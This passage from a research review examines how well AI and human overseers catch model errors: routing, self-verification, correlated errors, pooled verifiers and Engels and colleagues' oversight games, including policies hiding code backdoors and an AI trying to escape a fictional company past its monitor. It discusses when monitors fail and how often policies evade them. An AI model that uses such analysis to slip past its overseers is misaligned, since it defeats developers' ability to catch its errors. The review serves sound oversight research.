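Under the routing formula, a better model could reduce or end this gain. If the AI fact-checker were unsure about only 3% of sentences, and people still beat it by 10.8 points on those, routing would add 0.3 points. If people were no more accurate than the AI on those sentences, routing would add nothing. If the AI's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, routing would be like sending people a random sample of sentences, and sending them a random 14.6% would have lowered accuracy by about 1 point.

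*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on a wider range of tasks, found two of these problems. It compared people with GPT-5-mini on questions about science, long documents, factual claims and deception. The model got 68.9% right, people got 49.9% by majority vote, and routing questions between them reached only 69.3%. The model's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong. On the questions where it was least confident, people got 28.4% right and the model got 37.7%.

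People could still have helped, since they correctly answered about 29% of the questions the model got wrong, or 8.9% of all questions. A perfect router, which always picks the right answer if either people or the model have it, would have scored nearly 78%. The problem was telling, without knowing the answers, when to trust people over the model.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, looked for them in 3,957 tasks related to oversight, such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. They call the share of tasks where people are right and the AI is wrong the "opportunity". If the AI is right on a share p of tasks, and people get a share q of its errors right, then

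$$\text{opportunity} = (1-p)\,q$$

Claude Sonnet got 65.3% of the tasks right and groups of three people got 62.5%. People were right on 36.7% of the tasks that Sonnet got wrong, so sending every task to whichever party would get it right would have scored 78.0%, 12.7 points more than Sonnet alone. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, chosen after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two alone.

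If q stayed at 36.7%, the opportunity would be only 1.8 points for a model that is right 95% of the time. Shi and colleagues also deliberately picked tasks on which models often failed, so their 12.7 points can't be used to estimate the opportunity on other tasks.

Some of this opportunity is also out of reach for any realistic router. On yes-or-no questions, a person who answers by tossing a coin will be right on half of the AI's errors. At Sonnet's accuracy, this would look like an opportunity of about 17 points, but nobody could tell in advance which tosses to trust. A small gain from routing may therefore reflect people's lucky guesses rather than a poor router.

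People were less useful as a check on the AI when it helped them. When they saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, their overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%. But they correctly answered 20.6% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, down from 36.7%, which cuts the opportunity from 12.7 points to about 7. In another method, Gemini broke the task into parts and filled in most of the answers. People's overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but they correctly answered only 21.8% of the questions Gemini got wrong, down from 36.2%. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish cause and effect. Still, the second result shows why overall accuracy is a poor measure of a person's value as an overseer, since assistance can raise it by making them agree with the AI more often.

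Jain and colleagues expect people to keep an advantage at least in judging what people want. That may be true, but their fact-checking experiment doesn't test it, and it would be hard to test with an answer key.

### When the people improve

Jain and colleagues repeated the fact-checking experiment with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. Individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, though some of the increase could reflect weaker raters dropping out. The paper gives conflicting figures for the first group's majority vote, 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in an appendix, so the individual scores are a safer measure of improvement.

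Evidence from the AI no longer made a clear difference. Routing reached 90.3% with unassisted majority votes and 90.5% with assisted ones. Showing people everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered their individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

The fact-checker's verdicts were the same as in the first experiment, so its accuracy was still 87.7%, but people's unassisted accuracy had risen. They gained less from the AI's help because they needed it less, but they improved more on the AI's results. Routing to unassisted people now raised accuracy 2.6 points above the fact-checker's own, up from 1.6, and removed about 21% of its errors, up from 13%.

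## Does the gain last if the overseer improves with the policy?

In Jain and colleagues' study, the people got better at fact-checking while the AI stayed the same. AI overseers tend to improve along with the policy, because a developer can use each new model as both policy and overseer. Whether the gain lasts then depends on whether checking improves as fast as answering.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this gain with the generation-verification gap, the rise in a model's accuracy when it checks its own answers and keeps only those it rates highly.

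### One experiment, two trends

Let $p_x$ be a model's accuracy on question x, and $p'_x$ the accuracy of the answers it keeps. Song and colleagues define an absolute gap and a relative gap, both averaged over questions:

$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[p'_x - p_x\right], \qquad \text{relative gap} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{p'_x - p_x}{1-p_x}\right]$$

They tested open models from 2023 and 2024 that had only been pre-trained. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. In one version of the test, the model scored each of its answers from 1 to 10 and kept those with at least 8. The absolute gap showed no clear trend as pre-training computation increased, but the relative gap grew roughly in line with the logarithm of that computation.

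The four Qwen-2 models show both trends. The fourth column is the gap divided by the model's overall error rate.

| Parameters | Accuracy alone | Gap (points) | Share of all errors removed | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2% | 0.64 | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 2.78 | 5.4% | 10.0% |
| 7 billion | 76.4% | 1.97 | 8.4% | 13.7% |
| 72 billion | 81.7% | 2.08 | 11.4% | 14.3% |

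As the models grow from 1.5 billion parameters upwards, there are fewer errors to remove, and the models remove a larger share of them. The gap in points therefore falls slightly, while the relative gap rises.

The relative gap is larger than the share of all errors removed because it gives every question equal weight, including those with few errors. Suppose checking raises accuracy from 50% to 52% on one question and from 90% to 95% on another. It removes 4% of the errors on the first and 50% on the second, so the relative gap is the average, 27%. But over a hundred attempts at each question, checking removes 7 of 60 errors, or 12%.

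The relative gap can also rise without any improvement in checking, because a filter with fixed acceptance rates removes a larger share of errors as baseline accuracy rises. If we treat the benchmark as a single problem, checking multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.12 for the 1.5-billion model and 1.16 for the 72-billion one. With a multiplier of 1.12, the 72-billion model would still have removed about 9% of its errors, so more than half of the rise from 5.4% to 11.4% comes from the higher baseline.

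The trend also depends on how the model checks answers. When the Qwen-1.5 models labelled answers correct or incorrect, the relative gap was about 16% at 7 billion parameters, minus 16% at 14 billion and 19% at 72 billion. Models with further training to follow instructions, which are the ones people use, didn't show a consistent trend either.

In a separate test, Song and colleagues varied the policy and the verifier independently. The gain shrank as the policy got larger and grew as the verifier got larger. When one model does both jobs, these effects work against each other, which may be why the absolute gap stayed roughly level.

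Sometimes checking starts to help only once the model is more capable. On small sudoku puzzles, checking raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model from 8.8% to 25.8%, while the smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing. On trivia questions, the gain stayed below one percentage point at every size, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it.

Repeated self-checking soon stops working. Song and colleagues trained models on the answers they had accepted, then had the updated models check their own new answers. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly for a 72-billion-parameter model as for a 7-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's answers also became less varied, probably because it kept accepting some of the same wrong answers. Variety still fell when a 72-billion-parameter model did the checking, but not when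 the researchers used the answer key.

### Checking its own answers or another family's

Lu and colleagues compared self-checking with checking by other models, using 37 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and nine benchmarks covering mathematics, logic puzzles, science and general knowledge. They measured verifier gain, which is the verifier's precision minus the policy's accuracy. This measure can overstate the benefit when a benchmark mixes easy and hard problems.

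They validated it by resampling, with 12 models each serving as both policy and verifier. It predicted the actual improvement better with up to ten attempts than with up to three. The 12 models were the three smallest from each of four families, so the test included no model above 14 billion parameters.

The main comparison used 21 post-trained models. Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more when another model in their family checked them, and most when a model from a different family did. Models that were better at solving problems didn't gain more from checking themselves. They were more likely than weaker models to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

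Part of this difference may come from the policies instead of the verifiers. Many of the policies that a strong model checks from other families are weaker than it is. Weaker policies usually gain more from the same verifier, so checking others would look more useful even if the verifier had no bias towards its own answers. A fairer test would have a model and an equally accurate one from another family both check the first model's answers.

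Lu and colleagues also measured how similar the two models' written solutions were. Across 108 pairs of models from different families, verifiers tended to accept more wrong answers and produce a smaller gain when the solutions were more similar. This suggests that verifiers favour reasoning like their own, although similar pairs may also tend to include stronger policies.

Their comparison of models before and after reasoning training is more convincing evidence that training can improve verification. Training made Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models better at checking other families' answers, but they gained less from checking their own. The other families' answers were largely the same in both cases, so the improvement must come mostly from better verification. The decline in self-checking is harder to interpret because training also raised Qwen3's accuracy by an average of 35 points, leaving fewer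 errors to catch.

### Do newer models already check themselves?

Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models gain little from a separate check because they already check their work while answering. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models did so in 96% and 73% of their outputs, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If that explanation is right, self-checking still helps, but its benefit is now part of the policy's baseline accuracy.

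The evidence for this is weak. The percentages come from a search for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "mistake", and a model can write "wait" without finding or correcting anything. There are also only four families, and the two that check themselves often are the most accurate. The "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so the families aren't fully separate.

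In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) looked at what such checks accomplish. They collected 3,427 mathematical solutions from each of eight reasoning models, including two that Lu and colleagues also tested, and compared the first answer in each solution with the final one. Over 90% of the later reasoning steps confirmed the previous answer. The reasoning after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

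*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found even less benefit for DeepSeek-R1. Checking after the first answer corrected only five failed answers, and all five corrections were to formatting.

These results weaken the explanation but don't rule it out. A gain of 1.4 to 3.5 points is about what Song and colleagues found for separate checks by many older models, so the newer models may already have made a gain of that size before any separate check. They may also correct mistakes before writing down a first answer, and Kang and colleagues didn't count those corrections. But a model that nearly always confirms its first answer may be unable to see its own mistakes, however often it checks. Researchers could test this by stopping Qwen3 at its first answer and seeing whether a separate check then helps more.

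### Learning to recognise a fact before recalling it

Checking and answering may also improve at different times. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre taught 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, to two sizes of model from each of four families. The training text stated each fact in ten ways but contained no questions. After each pass through the text, the researchers asked the models to recall the facts and to judge whether statements about them were true or false.

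All the models learned to recognise facts before they could recall them, so their checking accuracy at first exceeded their answering accuracy. The gap then shrank as both approached their maximum, although it never closed in one small model. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the gap widened again, because the models lost the ability to recall the original facts sooner than the ability to recognise them.

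Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, using share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither recall nor recognise the most obscure facts. They could recognise better-known facts but not reliably recall them, and could do both with the best-known. More reasoning didn't close the gap.

The filtering formula also predicts a rise and fall, but for a different reason. The formula keeps the verifier's acceptance rates fixed and changes only the policy's accuracy. Davidson and colleagues measured two abilities that develop at different speeds, and they compared checking accuracy with answering accuracy, not accuracy with and without a filter. The table shows how much the two measures can differ. The middle row uses GPT 5.4's results on basketball scores from around 2013, and the other rows are made up.

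| Answers right | True statements accepted | False statements accepted | Checking minus answering accuracy | Gain from filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 12% | 83 points | 5 points |
| 50% | 80% | 12% | 34 points | 37 points |
| 95% | 97% | 5% | 1 point | 5 points |

The difference between checking and answering is greatest when the policy can hardly answer at all, but a filter then has almost no right answers to keep, so the gain from filtering peaks later. By the end, both are small because the policy is nearly always right.

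The 37-point figure is almost certainly too high for real use. The calculation assumes that all the games are equally hard for GPT 5.4, and that the model can reject its own mistakes as easily as the false scores the researchers gave it. Its own mistakes may be harder to reject, which would help explain why Song and colleagues found almost no gain on trivia, where models judged their own wrong answers.

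Training an overseer on new facts creates another problem. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer but often accepted both the old and new answers as true. An overseer trained this way could approve outdated answers that it would not produce itself.

### When the overseer makes the same mistakes

Using a different model as the overseer helps only if it makes different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a score named CAPA:

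$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models would choose the same option if each picked according to its own probabilities, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree if their errors were independent. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy alone would produce, and 1 means they always agree.

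For example, suppose two models each put all their probability on one option per question and get 80% of four-option questions right. By chance, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is about 0.65. If they actually agree on 75% of the questions, the CAPA score is about 0.28. Without the correction for chance agreement, accurate models would seem similar because they both get most questions right.

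Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions made the models only slightly more similar, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found this trend. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on one collection of tests and 60% on another.

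Judges also gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. In tests with nine judges and no answer key, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). For every judge, similarity still predicted higher marks after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. This supports the idea that verifiers favour familiar reasoning, because a stronger policy can't fully explain the higher marks here.

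In weak-to-strong training, students also improved more when their mistakes differed from the supervisor's, across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy. These results are correlational and rely on multiple-choice questions to measure similarity, so they don't establish that making an overseer less similar would increase the gain.

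A simple model shows what happens if policy and overseer improve equally. Suppose both get a share p of the questions right, and the overseer solves each question itself and accepts any matching answer. If the policy is wrong, the overseer is also wrong with probability r, and their wrong answers then match with probability s. The acceptance rates are

$$f = rs, \qquad t = \frac{p-(1-p)(1-r)}{p}$$

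The table sets s at 60% and treats all questions as equally hard.

| Accuracy of both models | Overseer also wrong when policy is wrong | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 12.1 | 60% |
| 95% | 50% | 3.4 | 68% |
| 95% | 80% | 2.5 | 50% |
| 95% | 5% (independent errors) | 4.8 | 97% |

As both models improve, the gain in points shrinks in every case, but the overseer removes a larger share of the policy's errors if the overlap between the two models' errors stays the same. It removes a smaller share only if their errors become more alike, which is what Goel and colleagues found.

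Using an overseer from another company doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent of the policy's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because everyone gets a surprising event wrong.

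### Pooling many weak verifiers

Developers could also combine many verifiers in the hope that their mistakes cancel out, but a simple vote may not be enough. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote got 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

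Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, had more success by giving better verifiers more weight. Their method, Weaver, estimates each verifier's accuracy mostly from how often it agrees with the others, and uses correct labels for only 1% of the test data. If two verifiers agree more often than their overall acceptance rates would predict, Weaver infers that both verifiers' verdicts depend on whether the answer is correct.

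The experiment used 33 open reward models and judges to choose among 100 answers by Llama 3.3 70B. The figures are average accuracies across four benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Majority vote among the answers | 72.2% |
| One highly ranked reward model | 72.7% |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 69.1% |
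| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection | 91.9% |

Weaver removed 61% of the errors in the first answers. Self-checking added nothing, and its four scores average 68.2%, although the paper reports 66.9%. Averaging ten reward models hardly helped either, so using a variety of verifiers is useful only if the developer can tell which ones to trust.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues define the generation-verification gap as the performance of perfect selection minus that of actual selection, so a smaller gap is better. As Song and colleagues define it, a larger gap means checking helps more.

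Weaver's main weakness is that it assumes the verifiers' errors are independent. Two verifiers that share a blind spot agree more than expected, so the method would overrate both. Extra verifiers helped less and less, which the researchers attribute to shared errors on hard questions. They also describe a version that first groups questions by the share of correct answers. This grouping requires an answer key, so any score that relies on it would be too optimistic.

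Weaver's gain over majority voting was larger when the policy and its verifiers were both larger. With an 8-billion-parameter policy and verifiers no larger than that, Weaver raised accuracy from 57.2% to 70.0%, a gain of 12.8 points that removed 30% of errors. With a 70-billion-parameter policy and verifiers of up to 72 billion parameters, it raised accuracy from 71.6% to 87.6%, a gain of 16.0 points that removed 56% of errors. The odds of a right answer rose 1.7-fold in the smaller setup and 2.8-fold in the larger one, so the higher baseline can't explain the larger gain. But the larger setup could also draw on more verifiers, so we can't attribute the whole difference to their size.

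### More checks, or better ones?

Running the same check many times helps if the verifier sometimes notices a flaw and sometimes misses it. If each check has an independent 10% chance of finding the flaw, 64 checks will find it 99.9% of the time. Repeating the check doesn't help if the verifier misses the flaw for the same reason every time. Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models check each answer to a set of arithmetic problems 64 times. The larger models nearly always gave the same verdict on most answers, so repeating the check would have added little.

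Repeated checks seem more useful for long proofs, where each check may examine different steps. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used them to keep a verifier improving alongside a policy that writes mathematical proofs. The verifier examined each new proof several times, and further checks tested whether the flaws it reported were real. Testing the reported flaws matters because repeated checks create more chances for a false alarm. If each check wrongly faults a sound proof 5% of the time, the proof has only a 4% chance of passing all 64 checks.

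The confirmed flaws became training data for the next verifier, which then supplied the reward for the next policy. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely. The final model wrote proofs and checked each one 64 times. According to expert graders, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

The policy had to be trained to check its own work, though. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They then made accurate self-assessment worth 24% of the reward. The proofs that the final model picked as the best of its own 32 attempts scored much higher than its average attempt, although the scores came from the researchers' own verifier. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026)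 also found that models benefited from checking their own answers once they had been trained to do so. A small gain from self-checking may therefore reflect a lack of training in checking rather than a permanent limit.

Neither project kept an old verifier for comparison, so we don't know how much of the gain would have disappeared if the verifier had stopped improving. The best-supported option tested so far is to train the overseer specifically to check and to combine it with others that make different mistakes. Using the latest model to check itself is the least promising, unless it has been trained to check. Extra computation helps most when it is used for checks that can give different results. None of these methods can stop the gain in points from shrinking once the policy is nearly always right.

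## Can these results be extended to frontier systems?

Frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, are now nearly always right on many older tests, which leaves an overseer little to correct. But as models improve, people give them harder work. Forecasting the value of oversight therefore requires predicting both how good the models will be and what they will be doing.

### Oversight as a contest between two ratings

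Engels and colleagues made the most explicit attempt at such a forecast. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a policy with instructions to get past it. If g is a model's general ability, which they take from its Chatbot Arena rating, its skill at the game is

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_{\text{low}} & g \le g_1 \\ E_{\text{low}} + \alpha\,(g-g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_{\text{high}} & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

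The two flat parts describe models too weak to play at all and models that already play perfectly. Between them, a model gains α points of skill for each point of general ability. The policy and the overseer have separate lines, and the same Elo formula used for debaters converts the gap between their ratings into the overseer's chance of winning.

Engels and colleagues estimated the lines for four games, using models from early 2025 and before:

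- **Mafia**: a group of villagers (the overseers) tries to identify the one player who is secretly killing them.
- **Debate**: a judge decides between two debaters after three rounds.
- **Backdoor Code**: the policy hides a flaw in a working program, and the overseer inspects the program.
- **Wargames**: one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates and decides who won.

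In Debate and Wargames, more capable policies did little or no better than less capable ones, while more capable overseers won more often. In Mafia, both sides improved with capability, but overseers improved faster. In Backdoor Code, policies improved faster than overseers. If these trends continued, a fixed overseer would do worse against stronger policies in Mafia and Backdoor Code, but about as well in Debate and Wargames. If both sides gained the same amount of general ability, the overseer would do worse only in Backdoor Code.

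In Engels and colleagues' backdoor experiment, stronger policies did better because they wrote working backdoors more often. A backdoor worked if the program still passed its original tests but produced a wrong output on an input that the policy chose. The overseer was no more likely to miss a working backdoor if a stronger model had written it. But Zhou and colleagues found that honest mistakes in mathematics were harder to detect when a stronger model made them. The backdoors may have been too crude to show this effect, since Engels and colleagues say that many would be obvious to a person.

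### What the 400-point figures mean

The study estimates that when a policy is 400 points above the overseer in general ability, the overseer succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The rates fall further as the gap widens.

A 400-point gap means that Chatbot Arena voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times as often as the weaker one's. The tested models had ratings between 1103 and 1377, so the largest gap between any two was 274 points, which corresponds to odds of less than five to one. All four figures are therefore extrapolations.

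These figures are also success rates rather than gains from oversight. A judge who guesses at random wins half of all debates, so 51.7% is a gain of 1.7 points. In Backdoor Code, the overseer is credited with a win whenever the policy fails to produce a working backdoor, which would happen even without an overseer, so the gain is at most 10 points. Engels and colleagues didn't run Wargames without a monitor, so how much the monitor helped is unknown.

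The Backdoor Code rules also have no penalty for false alarms, so an overseer that flagged every program would never lose. In real use, the policy would probably attack rarely. Suppose it inserts a backdoor in one program out of 1,000, and the overseer catches 10% of backdoors and wrongly flags 2% of sound programs. In 10,000 programs, the overseer would catch one backdoor and raise about 200 false alarms.

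### Do the lines stay straight?

The plateaus have been observed in at least one game. As a trial run, Engels and colleagues had models write programs to play a game in which players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a running total, and the first to reach 21 wins. Skill was flat among the weakest models, rose with general ability, and levelled off once models found the winning strategy.

The curves fitted to the oversight games include a plateau only where it improved the fit enough to justify an extra parameter. That rule is sensible for describing the data, but the data can't show a plateau that starts just beyond the strongest tested model. The 400-point estimates assume that no such plateau exists.

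This assumption matters a lot. Suppose the overseer wins half its games against the strongest policy tested, and a new policy is 400 points more capable. If the policy's skill keeps rising one point for each point of general ability, the overseer will win 9% of the time. If skill has already reached its plateau, the overseer will still win 50%, and if it starts rising two points for each point of general ability, the overseer will win 1%. The data from the tested policies are consistent with all three outcomes. The rate at which each side's skill rises with general ability also depends on the questions. In debates about one set of yes-or-no questions, general ability made little difference to either side.

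### Chains of overseers

A developer might avoid a wide capability gap between overseer and model by working up in steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Adding steps makes each contest easier for the overseer but also adds chances to fail, because every step has to succeed.

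In the simplest case, skill rises one point for each point of general ability on both sides. Let Δ be the total gap, n the number of steps, and a the overseer's rating advantage over an equally capable policy. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is

$$p_{\text{chain}} = \left(1+10^{(\Delta/n-a)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

The table applies this to a gap of 400 points.

| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
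|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

Splitting the gap into steps makes oversight less likely to succeed if the game gives the overseer no advantage, though a few steps help a little if the game favours the overseer. The success rates quoted above already use the best number of steps, up to twenty, so a developer couldn't improve on them by adding more.

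None of these experiments ran a chain of overseers. The formula multiplies results from single games, which assumes that failures at different steps are independent. If one overseer misses a flaw and passes the same blind spot on to the next, later steps may do little to correct it. The formula also assumes that a model becomes trustworthy once its overseer wins a game against it, but catching a model that inserts a backdoor doesn't make that model a reliable overseer.

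### What an extrapolation has to hold fixed

A new experiment can differ from an older one in its task, overseer, policy, or baseline. Which of these should change depends on the research question.

| Question | Task | Overseer | Policy | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this overseer add less as the policy improves? | Same | Same | Stronger | Each policy alone |
| Can overseers keep up with policies? | Same | Stronger | Stronger | Each policy alone |
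| Will oversight be worth paying for? | Whatever people assign | Whatever is available | Whatever is available | What people would do otherwise |

Few studies answer the first question cleanly. The games run by Engels and colleagues come close only in that each overseer faced many policies. Answering the first question also doesn't settle the third. For example, an overseer could accept 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, on every task and from every policy.

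| Policy | Task | Right alone | Right after filtering | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Old benchmark | 50% | 75% | 25 |
| Newer | Old benchmark | 95% | 98% | 3 |
| Newer | Work it now gets | 50% | 75% | 25 |

A researcher who kept using the old benchmark would report that the gain had dropped from 25 points to 3. The gain on that benchmark falls even when the overseer's judgement is unchanged, so it would be wrong to conclude that the overseer had become less useful. Someone who used each model for the hardest work it could do half the time would see no decline.

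A nearly solved benchmark is also poor for measuring error detection, because few real errors remain and mistakes in the answer key make up a larger share of the apparent ones. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that expert regrading exposed broken physics evaluations and showed that leading benchmarks are close to saturation.

### Stronger models get harder work

Success rates on delegated work still have much room to rise. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

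A researcher who delegated the shorter tasks in March and the longer ones in October would have seen the success rate rise only from 23% to 35%, even though it rose much more within each group. Success also varied by type of work. From August to mid-October, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned, so the figures don't isolate the improvement in the agents. But the value of oversight depends partly on the mix of tasks people choose to assign.

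These rates show how much room there is for human help but don't measure the help people give. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes an earlier OpenAI report that comes closer to measuring it. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. If all of those tasks would otherwise have failed, the interventions more than doubled the number of successes. The real effect was probably smaller, since some tasks would have succeeded anyway and some interventions may only have clarified what the researcher wanted.

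The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. If people assigned longer tasks as the time horizon grew, always matching it, the model's baseline accuracy would stay at 50% however capable it became. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, so people may struggle to tell what a model's time horizon is.

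If baseline accuracy stayed constant, there would be as much room for improvement, but the gain from filtering could still shrink. At a baseline of 50%, the drop in detection in Zhou and colleagues' most striking comparison would cut that gain to 3 points. If the overseer also accepted only 80% of right answers instead of 95% because the tasks were harder, filtering would lower accuracy by about 1 point.

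If what matters is the policy's competence relative to the task, moving to harder tasks can bring back the policy's errors without restoring the overseer's ability to find them. Half of the policy's work would then be wrong, and the overseer would approve most of it. This is worse than a saturated benchmark, where the overseer adds little because there is little to fix.

The amount of work to check is growing too. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per OpenAI researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. A researcher who spent an eight-hour day checking would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent activity. Running time is a poor measure of how much output there is to check, but it suggests that people will have to choose what to look at.

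### A smaller gain can be worth more

Accuracy counts every error equally, although a wrong figure in a draft matters less than a wrong command on a live system. A simple way to include the cost is

$$\text{losses avoided per task} = \text{error rate} \times \text{share caught} \times \text{cost per error}$$

Multiplying the first two terms gives the gain in accuracy, if people fix every error they catch and introduce no new ones. The table uses made-up figures for 1,000 tasks.

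| | Older model, short tasks | Newer model, long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 20% | 5% |
| Share caught | 50% | 30% |
| Cost per error | $100 | $2,000 |
| Gain in accuracy | 10 points | 1.5 points |
| Losses avoided | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Losses remaining | $10,000 | $70,000 |

The newer model makes fewer errors and the overseer catches a smaller share of them, so the gain in accuracy falls by 85%. But the losses that oversight prevents triple, because each error does twenty times as much damage. The losses it fails to prevent rise sevenfold. Oversight can therefore become both more valuable and less adequate.

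The cost of checking can reverse the result. At $5 a task, checking leaves a net benefit of $5,000 for the older model and $25,000 for the newer one. But longer tasks usually take longer to check, and at $40 a task, checking the newer model's work would cost $10,000 more than it saved, before counting the added cost of false alarms.

The calculation also assumes that overseers catch expensive errors as often as cheap ones. In the OpenAI summarisation experiment by Saunders and colleagues, critiques mostly helped people report additional minor flaws and omissions. If the 15 errors caught in the newer model's work were all minor and cost $100 each, oversight would save $1,500 instead of $30,000. Developers would need to measure the share of losses that oversight prevents, but few studies in this field record what an error would cost.

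### Checking olympiad proofs

Hard2Verify, a benchmark by Pandit and colleagues, is closer to frontier work than most tests of verifiers, because most of its problems require a proof and have no short answer to check against. It uses 80 problems from ten recent competitions. A solution counts as right only if every step is correct and justified.

The published acceptance rates imply that 42 of the 200 solutions were right. The policies included some of the best models of 2025, but the problems were hard enough to keep their combined baseline at 21%. We can also use these rates to calculate how many of the solutions each verifier accepted were right.

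| Verifier | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Accepted solutions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 of 42 | 0 of 158 | 21% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41 of 42 | 26 of 158 | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 41 of 42 | 32 of 158 | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 of 42 | 93 of 158 | 39% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 37 of 42 | 126 of 158 | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 36 of 42 | 148 of 158 | 78% |

The weaker verifiers approved nearly everything, so they were barely better than no verifier. GPT-5 was very useful, even though it was one of the three models that had written the solutions. So on tasks that the best policies usually fail, a verifier as strong as the policy can still help a great deal. The last column pools different problems, so it shows how well a verifier sorts solutions and probably overstates what a user would gain by asking for another attempt.

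GPT-5 was better at rejecting wrong solutions than at locating their errors. It rejected 94% of wrong solutions when Pandit and colleagues had it mark every step, but when they asked for the first wrong step, it identified the right one in 63% of them. This may not matter to a developer who wants to filter solutions, but one who uses the verdicts to train or correct the policy would often target the wrong step.

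Stronger models' errors were generally harder to catch, but the difficulty didn't follow accuracy exactly, even among three models on the same problems. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both caught the largest share of errors in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions, as expected. But both missed the most in Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although GPT-5 had produced more fully correct solutions.

Pandit and colleagues also compared the share of steps each model got right with the share of its own steps that it judged correctly. The second share was nearly always higher, and they concluded that checking tends to be easier than solving. But the two shares would be equal for a verifier that simply approved every step. The comparison therefore supports only the weaker claim that self-checking is more accurate than approving everything.

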